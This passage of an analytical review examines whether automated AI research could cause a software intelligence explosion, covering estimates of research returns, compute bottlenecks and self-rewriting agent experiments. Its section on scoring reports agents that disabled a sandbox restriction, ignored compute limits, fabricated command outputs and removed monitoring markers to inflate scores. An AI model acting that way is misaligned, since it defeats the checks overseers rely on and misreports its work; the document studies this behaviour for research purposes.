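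Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a system can have nearly all of its successor's technology but almost none of its effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a reaction, people had a pile that was almost able to. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its usual rate until an AI was capable enough to get around them.

The two men disagreed mainly about how AI's abilities would affect the economy, and data on AI research cannot settle that. The data bear on the narrower question in step 3 of the deferral argument, which is whether research speeds up once AI is doing it. Even if it does, Christiano could be right, because a smoothly accelerating curve passes through every intermediate speed.

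### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists already had an equation for how research effort turns into progress. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to several kinds of software. It has the form

growth rate of *A* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *R*^λ

where

- *A* is the efficiency of the software
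- *R* is the research effort at the time, such as the number of researchers
- β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves
- λ measures how much it helps to add researchers. It is 1 if twice as many make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work
- θ sets the overall pace.

The returns to software research, *r*, equal λ/β. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If cumulative effort doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, *r* is 1.5. *r* measures how fast Bostrom's recalcitrance rises, and researchers can estimate it while humans are still doing the research.

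Now suppose that AI takes over the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation from the earlier debates, with a feedback exponent of 1 + λ − β. If parallel effort loses nothing, λ is 1 and β is 1/*r*, so

p = 2 − 1/r

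At *r* = 1, every doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many AIs are doing it, so the pace stays the same. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The *q* that came out of Hanson's 1998 list of ideas is equal to 1/*r*, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had any data on it.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the others go as follows.

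| *r* | *p* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 256 years | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

As with the growth curves from the 1998 debate, the early differences are small. The second doubling takes 7.1 months at *r* = 0.8 and 5.3 months at *r* = 1.2, so an estimate of *r* has to be quite precise to be much use for forecasting.

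### Chess, vision and other software

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day, and had 255 observations of the program's efficiency. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests a slowdown, but the data do not rule out a value of 1.

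A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The shortcut is reliable only when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, but Stockfish had a jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for four other fields.

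| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median *r* | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers lies wholly above it. The evidence for these estimates is also thin. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had one figure for progress over the whole period. They began with a very broad assumption about *r* (a 90% range of 0.03 to 37.5) and used that one figure to narrow it. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field. If much of the progress came from ideas in a neighbouring field, or if the average author became less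 productive, the count is the wrong measure of effort and the estimate of *r* is wrong too.

### From vision to an intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson considered vision the closest of these fields to the most advanced AI. They argued that its *r* of about 1.4 leaves out two sources of progress. Developers improve models after training, for instance with better scaffolds, and new models can do things that old ones could not do at any price. Each might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, so they estimated a range of roughly 1 to 4.

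But researchers made this progress while computing power was growing fast, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI fully automates the research, hardware stays constant and people do not step in to slow things down.

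The answer depends on how much Eth and Davidson lower their estimates to account for fixed chips. Almost the whole original range implies acceleration, while the lowered range runs from a near standstill to an explosion. They chose the size of the adjustment by judgement, since nobody had measured progress with the chips held constant.

The vision data also differ from the theory in that they measure the computing needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. In one comparison of vision systems, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16, so the two may move together, though the comparison covered only one field over a few years.

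Progress could still be fast with an *r* below 1. Full automation would suddenly increase research labour, and Eth and Davidson suppose that this might shorten the first doubling to a month. With *r* at 0.7, software would then improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown became obvious.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated how far the acceleration would go. Their simulations include *r*, the initial speed-up from automation, the loss from working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve on fixed chips. Forethought, which published the paper, estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same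 period.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in software might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Their estimate of the distance to the limits is especially speculative, because they made it by asking people for guesses. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that the real uncertainty about this distance was far wider than the simulations allowed. The chance of a very large explosion depends heavily on the distance, since growth cannot continue past the limit whatever *r* is.

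### The estimates of 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the 90% intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, which would mean a slowdown. The third is 1.07 to 3.21.

Chan and colleagues used the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how soon progress could become ten times faster:

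1. The feedback exponent is 1 + 1.40 − 1.01 = 1.39, the value Li and colleagues used in their illustration.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. The growth rate is ten times higher after 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. But the same equation reaches infinity less than two months later, so the forecast relies on it very close to the point where it must fail. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

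The forecast also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect progress to less than double, because people get in each other's way. Historical data are little help in estimating λ. Erdil and colleagues showed that when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β but not λ and β separately. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, but λ also affects when it does. With *r* unchanged, progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months in the forecast, 23 months if λ is 1, and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

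Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both researchers and computing power as research effort. By their figures, the efficiency of AI algorithms, the number of researchers at leading companies and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives a return of about 1, whatever the relative weight of chips and people, because both have grown at about the same rate.

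Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether today's AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With a return of 1, that gain must double research effort to keep the pace from falling, or raise it by about 15% per point. A rough calculation from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gives 9% per point, so they concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

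That conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5 times to ten times a year. At ten times, the return would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure. But they think 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The estimates of *r* can also be used to estimate the delay caused by a slow start. Suppose that the optimised version of a system starts at a pace that would double its ability in six months, and the slow version starts with a tenth of that ability. With λ at 1, the earlier formula for the delay puts the slow version 15 months behind if *r* is 0.8, 20 months if it is 1, and 28 months if it is 1.4. A team that could get the same tenfold speed-up from a year of work by hand would save time by doing so at any of these values.

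### Compute bottlenecks

The calculations so far leave out the extra chips that a growing number of AI researchers would need for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if an expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. All of them would have ideas to test on the same stock of chips.

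How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two count equally at the start, and labour then grows while computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
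| 2 | 30 times | 250,500 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding computers raises research effort only up to a limit, because the extra researchers end up waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, *r* must be greater than 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be greater than 1, so with a share of one third, *r* must exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

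They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests computing power can substitute for researchers. In this version of the model, σ is 2.58 and computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

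The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that useful experiments must grow with the leading models, so a computer that could once run a hundred informative experiments may now run only one. By this measure, the price of an experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ becomes −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

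The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether we assume that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs only 10%. An error of that size would not change σ if it were the same for every company and year, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

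Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AIs could also find bugs before a run begins and stop it as soon as the result is clear. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage of this kind does not remove the bottleneck. If experiments can be a thousand times smaller than the leading model, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the experiments still have to grow as the model grows. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. More efficient software does not help either, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the leading model by the same factor.

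A fixed stock of chips could also lower *r*, because some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If progress on a fixed stock of chips resembled the lower figure, an *r* of 1.4 would drop to about 0.6.

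### The time it takes to train a new model

A better training method does not improve the workforce until someone has trained a model with it. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If every generation needed a run of that length, there could be at most one new generation every three months, however many AIs were doing research.

Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut its length to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays below 20 months however many runs there are. At 75%, it stays below eight months.

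Shortening runs uses up some of the gain that would otherwise drive the feedback. In the example, a 30-fold gain is 4.9 doublings, of which 1.6 go into shortening runs. If only the remaining 3.3 add to research labour, *r* has to exceed about 1.5, instead of 1, for growth to accelerate. Runs also cannot shrink forever, and once they reach a minimum length, Li and colleagues' result about fixed delays applies. A minimum of a few days would still allow extremely fast progress.

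Developers may be able to avoid some retraining by improving a model's scaffold or giving an existing model a little extra training. Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the period between the first fully automated research and superhuman AI up to three times as long. This would delay superhuman AI without preventing it, but the estimate comes from a simple model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress, which depends on how short a useful training run can become.

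### Work that AI does not speed up

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for acceleration to stall. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing needed to build a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the process that AI had not improved. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing, such as making existing code run faster, and least with designing new architectures, which take expensive experiments to evaluate.

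*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Running more copies of the same AI therefore has diminishing returns, and a software explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The model leaves out experiments and training, so the objection about chips remains unanswered.

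### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make runaway self-improvement unlikely. One of his examples is Moore's law. By the 2010s, doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If ideas for improving AI also get harder to find, an AI would need ever more effort to keep improving at the same pace.

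Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which suggests an *r* of around 5. Each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before, whereas an AI that doubles its efficiency doubles its research workforce. Eth and Davidson report similar values, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for recent graphics chips. They think both are somewhat too high, because manufacturing experience and larger production runs also lowered costs. The feedback can therefore continue even if ideas become much harder to find, as long as the difficulty rises more slowly than the workforce.

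Thorstad's argument looks stronger for the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues estimated an *r* of only 0.25 for US productivity. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 66 years of data were about as useful as three independent observations for telling β and λ apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research effort, as economists had measured it, had no effect on productivity.

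Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on tasks such as chess. Stockfish, for example, gains about 99 rating points from each doubling of its computing power, by the conversion Erdil and colleagues used, so a program whose efficiency grows exponentially gains the same number of points every year. If intelligence resembles a chess rating, an *r* of 1 would produce steady improvement and no explosion.

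Estimates of *r* avoid the problem by measuring efficiency. Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled whenever a change helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. But to convert a gain in ability into a number of copies, one has to know how much more a cleverer researcher contributes. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call this potentially questionable. They add that the assumption could also understate the gain, because even enormous numbers of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Thorstad's objection depends on how many extra researchers a better one is worth, which efficiency data alone do not show.

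## 2023–2026: programs that rewrite their own code

The estimates of *r* come from human research. Since 2023, researchers have also built small systems that rewrite their own code, which gives a more direct test of whether one improvement helps a program find the next. Unlike EURISKO, a language model can edit a program that nobody has prepared for it, because it has learned from vast amounts of ordinary code.

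### Scaffold, training code and weights

A system built on a language model could change its weights, its training code or its scaffold. The weights are the billions of numbers in the model that determine its output. The training code sets those numbers by running the model on data. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, including its prompts and tools.

The scaffold is the easiest part to rewrite. The model can read it, changes take effect immediately, and the system can test them on a few dozen tasks. Testing a change to the training code requires training a model with it, which can take months for the largest models. People don't understand weights well enough to edit them the way a programmer edits code, so systems usually change them through further training, for example on answers the model wrote itself.

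Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, point out that developers of leading models already use models to create training data and grade answers. They consider AI that rewrites its own architecture and code "still in its infancy". Models therefore help to change their successors' weights, but by methods that people designed. Most experiments on self-rewriting programs change the scaffold and leave the weights fixed.

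### An improver applied to itself

For one of the simplest experiments, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program, the improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code:

1. The improver asks the model for new versions of the improver.
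2. Each new version tries to improve a set of test programs. Its score is the average score of the programs it returns.
3. The best version replaces the old improver, and the process starts again.

In symbols, improver number *t* is

I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

where *L* is the language model, which never changes, and *û* is the scoring rule in step 2. The old improver appears twice because it is both the program doing the work and the program it works on.

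The test task was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten bits when some of the examples had wrong labels. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. Some of the new improvers kept several good candidates at each stage instead of one, or took fewer risks as the search went on.

GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated programs that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5's average score fell over successive rounds, and only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Mixtral, an open model, also declined, but more gradually.

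Some of GPT-3.5's changes did no harm to the short test programs but damaged the longer improver. One change replaced bits of text at random, with a small chance of altering each line. When most of GPT-3.5's proposals were harmful, the scoring could also favour an improver that returned its input unchanged and so could no longer improve any program, including itself.

GPT-4 started with a lower score than GPT-3.5, but the outcome depended on how good each model was at improving programs, not on its starting score. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports a similar split in a later experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process while it worked. With a strong model, this beat the processes that people had designed in advance, but with a medium one it lost to them.

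Slowness and weakness therefore affect the deferral argument differently. A slow improver built on a good model makes the same useful changes, only later. If the model is weak, the improver makes harmful changes, and running it for longer can make things worse.

### Agents that edit themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system began with one coding agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced a new agent:

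1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents go on to attempt 200.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

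The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the fraction of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only a fifth but has no children gets 0.047, so the system still picks it about half as often.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. In a separate experiment, the system used a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to solve exercises from Polyglot, a set that covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions that each lacked one part of the design, to find out which parts mattered.

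| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

In the third row, the agent that improves the others is never improved itself. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so self-modification accounts for roughly a third of the total. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change handicapped every later agent.

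Some evidence also suggests that the agents became better at changing themselves. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made all the changes. These SWE-bench results come from a single run of each version, but three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version in which the starting agent made all the changes. The cheaper version gained more per dollar, but its progress soon tapered off. Most of the full run's cost came from testing. About 41 of the 80 agents could still edit code, and testing each of them on 60 tasks cost roughly $350, for a total of more than $14,000.

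*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a system that tries varied changes, inspects the code and combines the compatible ones, without using benchmark scores to choose which to keep. A wide search would take much less computation this way, but the model would have to tell from the code alone which changes help. Zhang and colleagues had relied on tests because this is hard to judge. For example, a new testing tool may look useful but confuse the agent.

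The final agents could replace a single piece of text in a file, while the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. Such changes raised the score, but the better agents cost more to run than the original. According to the deferral argument, a wasteful first version should become more efficient. The opposite happened here, and the scoring did not reward cheaper agents.

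### Changing the way improvements are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step in which o1 suggested improvements, because people had written that step specifically for coding. The design was also based on the assumption that an agent that codes better also modifies itself better. That is reasonable for coding tasks, but learning to write better poetry, for example, does not teach an agent to edit its own code.

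Several successors changed other parts of the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive all its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which writes itself new tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) singles out two systems that can edit the improvement procedure itself, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents.

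In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and let it edit all of its own code. They kept the archive and left the rules for choosing parents and testing agents fixed. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the program improved from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%, so making the improvement procedure editable brought no clear advantage in coding.

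It made more difference outside coding. One task, paper review, was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated robot learns from. The table gives the median score of five runs on tasks the agents had not practised on. The best possible score for paper review is 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
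| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as written for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The initial scores of zero make the gains look larger than they were. The starting agent failed at paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. The lead over the hand-adapted system could also be due to chance. The program seems to have done for itself roughly what people had done by hand for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

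It did so partly by keeping better records. Without being told to, it wrote code to track scores across generations and to save its conclusions in a memory. After one version began to accept 94% of papers, for instance, the memory recorded that an earlier change had over-corrected, and the next version got stricter criteria for rejection.

### Whether later rounds went faster

A program that is getting better at improving itself should need less work for each comparable gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses this as its criterion for recursive self-improvement, and requires the decrease to continue across a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

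Benchmark scores are a poor way to check whether self-improvement is accelerating, because they cannot go above 100%. Suppose every round halves the number of tasks an agent fails. Its score goes from 50% to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.8%, so the gains shrink even though each round removes the same share of the failures. Even an accelerating system would appear to slow down near 100%.

*Hyperagents* includes a better test. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them 50 rounds on the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the improvers fixed during these rounds so that the result would measure only what the improvers had already learned.

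- The original improver produced an agent that scored 0.
- The evolved improvers produced agents that scored 0.63.
- An evolved improver that had to start from the original task program did almost as well, at 0.62.
- Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.

The skill at making improvements had therefore carried over, separately from any skill at the tasks themselves. This is good evidence for one step of recursive self-improvement, but the comparison covers only a bare starting point and one stage of evolved improvers. Testing for acceleration would require comparing improvers from, say, rounds 25, 50 and 100 on the same new task with the same budget.

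Zhang and colleagues also let both kinds of system keep improving themselves on the mathematics task for 200 rounds. The one that began with evolved improvers reached 0.64 and the one that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. It is encouraging for the deferral argument that the system with the poor start caught up, but this may have happened because the leader had little room left to improve. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

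The system also had less room to improve when it started from a good program. Starting with a grading program written by experts, it raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% in 200 rounds. Researchers usually give these systems deliberately simple starting programs, so the large gains elsewhere come partly from adding things that a human engineer would have included from the start.

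The other experiments provide less evidence about pace. The Self-Taught Optimizer's gains with GPT-4 covered only a few rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores fell twice along the best agent's line of descent, and its creators left open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

### Other tasks and other models

The self-improved version of the Self-Taught Optimizer beat the original on five tasks that had played no part in its development.

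| Task | Original improver | Self-improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Finding the hidden rule without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

These are all small search problems with an exact score, so a better general search method is likely to help. The gains still ranged from less than two points to 54.

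Agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on one benchmark also improved on the other. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The gain was smaller for the agent from Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20%.

When the model was changed, the evolved agent kept a large advantage over the starting agent on SWE-bench but only a small one on Polyglot. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the agent had evolved with o3-mini, switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 32.0% for the starting agent and 33.3% for the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements work across models, but the gain on Polyglot was only 1.3 percentage points.

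On Polyglot, switching models raised the score more than eighty rounds of self-modification did. After those rounds, o3-mini reached 30.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the original scaffold. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks can require changes to several large files, which is awkward for a model that has to overwrite whole files. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing a single file from scratch, so a better editing tool helps less and the model's ability matters more.

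### A ceiling set by the model

A fixed model puts an upper limit on what changes to the scaffold can achieve, if there is some best score *B* that the model could reach with any scaffold it can build. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues express this with a short proof. If the system starts at a score of *V*₀ and gains *η*₁, *η*₂ and so on in later rounds, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If a system's gains continue forever but have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero. If the system starts at 20% and *B* is 60%, its future gains can total at most 40 points. Exceeding *B* requires changing the weights or the architecture.

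The proof does not establish how soon the ceiling takes effect. A new tool can let the system make or check changes that it could not before. For example, an agent might write a script for isolating tests and reuse it in later rounds. Gains might therefore hold steady or even grow for a while with the same model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep the model fixed and add such abilities one at a time, but they have not run it.

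Researchers gave agents several rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, in a total of 1,650 runs, and found that the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. The cause is uncertain, because the bugs that remained were also the hardest. The amount of code that programmers changed declined similarly over a session, both with AI tools and before such tools existed.

The same experiment is relevant to growth models that treat better software as a larger number of AI researchers. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents that used two models from one company. Some of the 55 bugs were too hard for all 30 agents, and 23 were too hard for most of them. A team that chooses its best agent's answer reaches that agent's limit sooner but does not exceed it. More varied models might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

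None of the scaffold experiments trained a new model to get past the ceiling. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes letting agents rewrite their training code as well, but leaves this for later because training is so expensive. It also acknowledges that better models had allowed simpler scaffolds on coding benchmarks. Some self-made improvements may therefore become unnecessary with the next model, just as a faster computer can make some earlier optimisation unnecessary.

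### When the score goes up and the program does not improve

All of these systems keep changes that raise a score, so they also keep changes that exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one version of the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment, a program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code put its accuracy at more than 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues did not enforce computing limits, programs that ignored the limits did better and replaced those that followed them.

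Zelikman and colleagues also asked for 10,000 new versions of the improver and checked how many switched off a safety restriction on running code. GPT-4 did so in 0.42% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. A warning did not reduce the rate. Where the generated code included a reason, it was usually efficiency.

The clearest case of cheating comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude sometimes made up a command and its results instead of running one, and the researchers set the system to fix this. They added markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. The scoring program counted tool use as imaginary if the markers appeared in text the model had written. One agent removed the markers, although it had been told not to change them, and got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

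Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated to raise their scores, much as EURISKO's heuristic H59 had inflated its own rating. Hiding the scoring code from the agents made cheating less common but did not prevent it.

### Speeding up the training of the model beneath

Optimisation is easier to check than redesign. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that makes use of this difference, with Gemini models that improve code. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores each version. The models propose edits, the system tests them, and a database keeps promising versions as material for further edits.

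One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it made the kernel 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Running 23% faster saves about 19% of a task's time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5%.

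This is a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and speeds up Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with better models. But the loop is very weak. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is about a day. Suppose Google uses the saving to train a model with 1% more computing, and this makes AlphaEvolve 1% more productive. If the next round would have saved 1% anyway, it now saves 1.01%, so the feedback has added a hundredth of a percentage point.

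Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that pace, the field as a whole achieves a 1% saving about every three days.

Google DeepMind reports other gains. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of attention, a central operation in language models, by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for one of Google's chips. Engineers accepted the circuit only after checks that it still worked correctly.

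With AlphaEvolve, kernel optimisation that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. This is the best practical support in these experiments for leaving optimisation until later. A team that expects such a tool has less reason to spend weeks on a kernel today, provided the slow kernel does not delay the tool itself. But in this role AlphaEvolve resembles an optimising compiler more than a seed AI, since people choose the code, write the test and deploy the result.

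AlphaEvolve's method works on a wide range of problems. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. On these problems, the early search programs made large gains from simple starting points and later ones made fine adjustments, so progress did not speed up within a run. The Gemini models stayed the same throughout. AlphaEvolve can revise the instructions it gives them, but not the test used to judge improvements.

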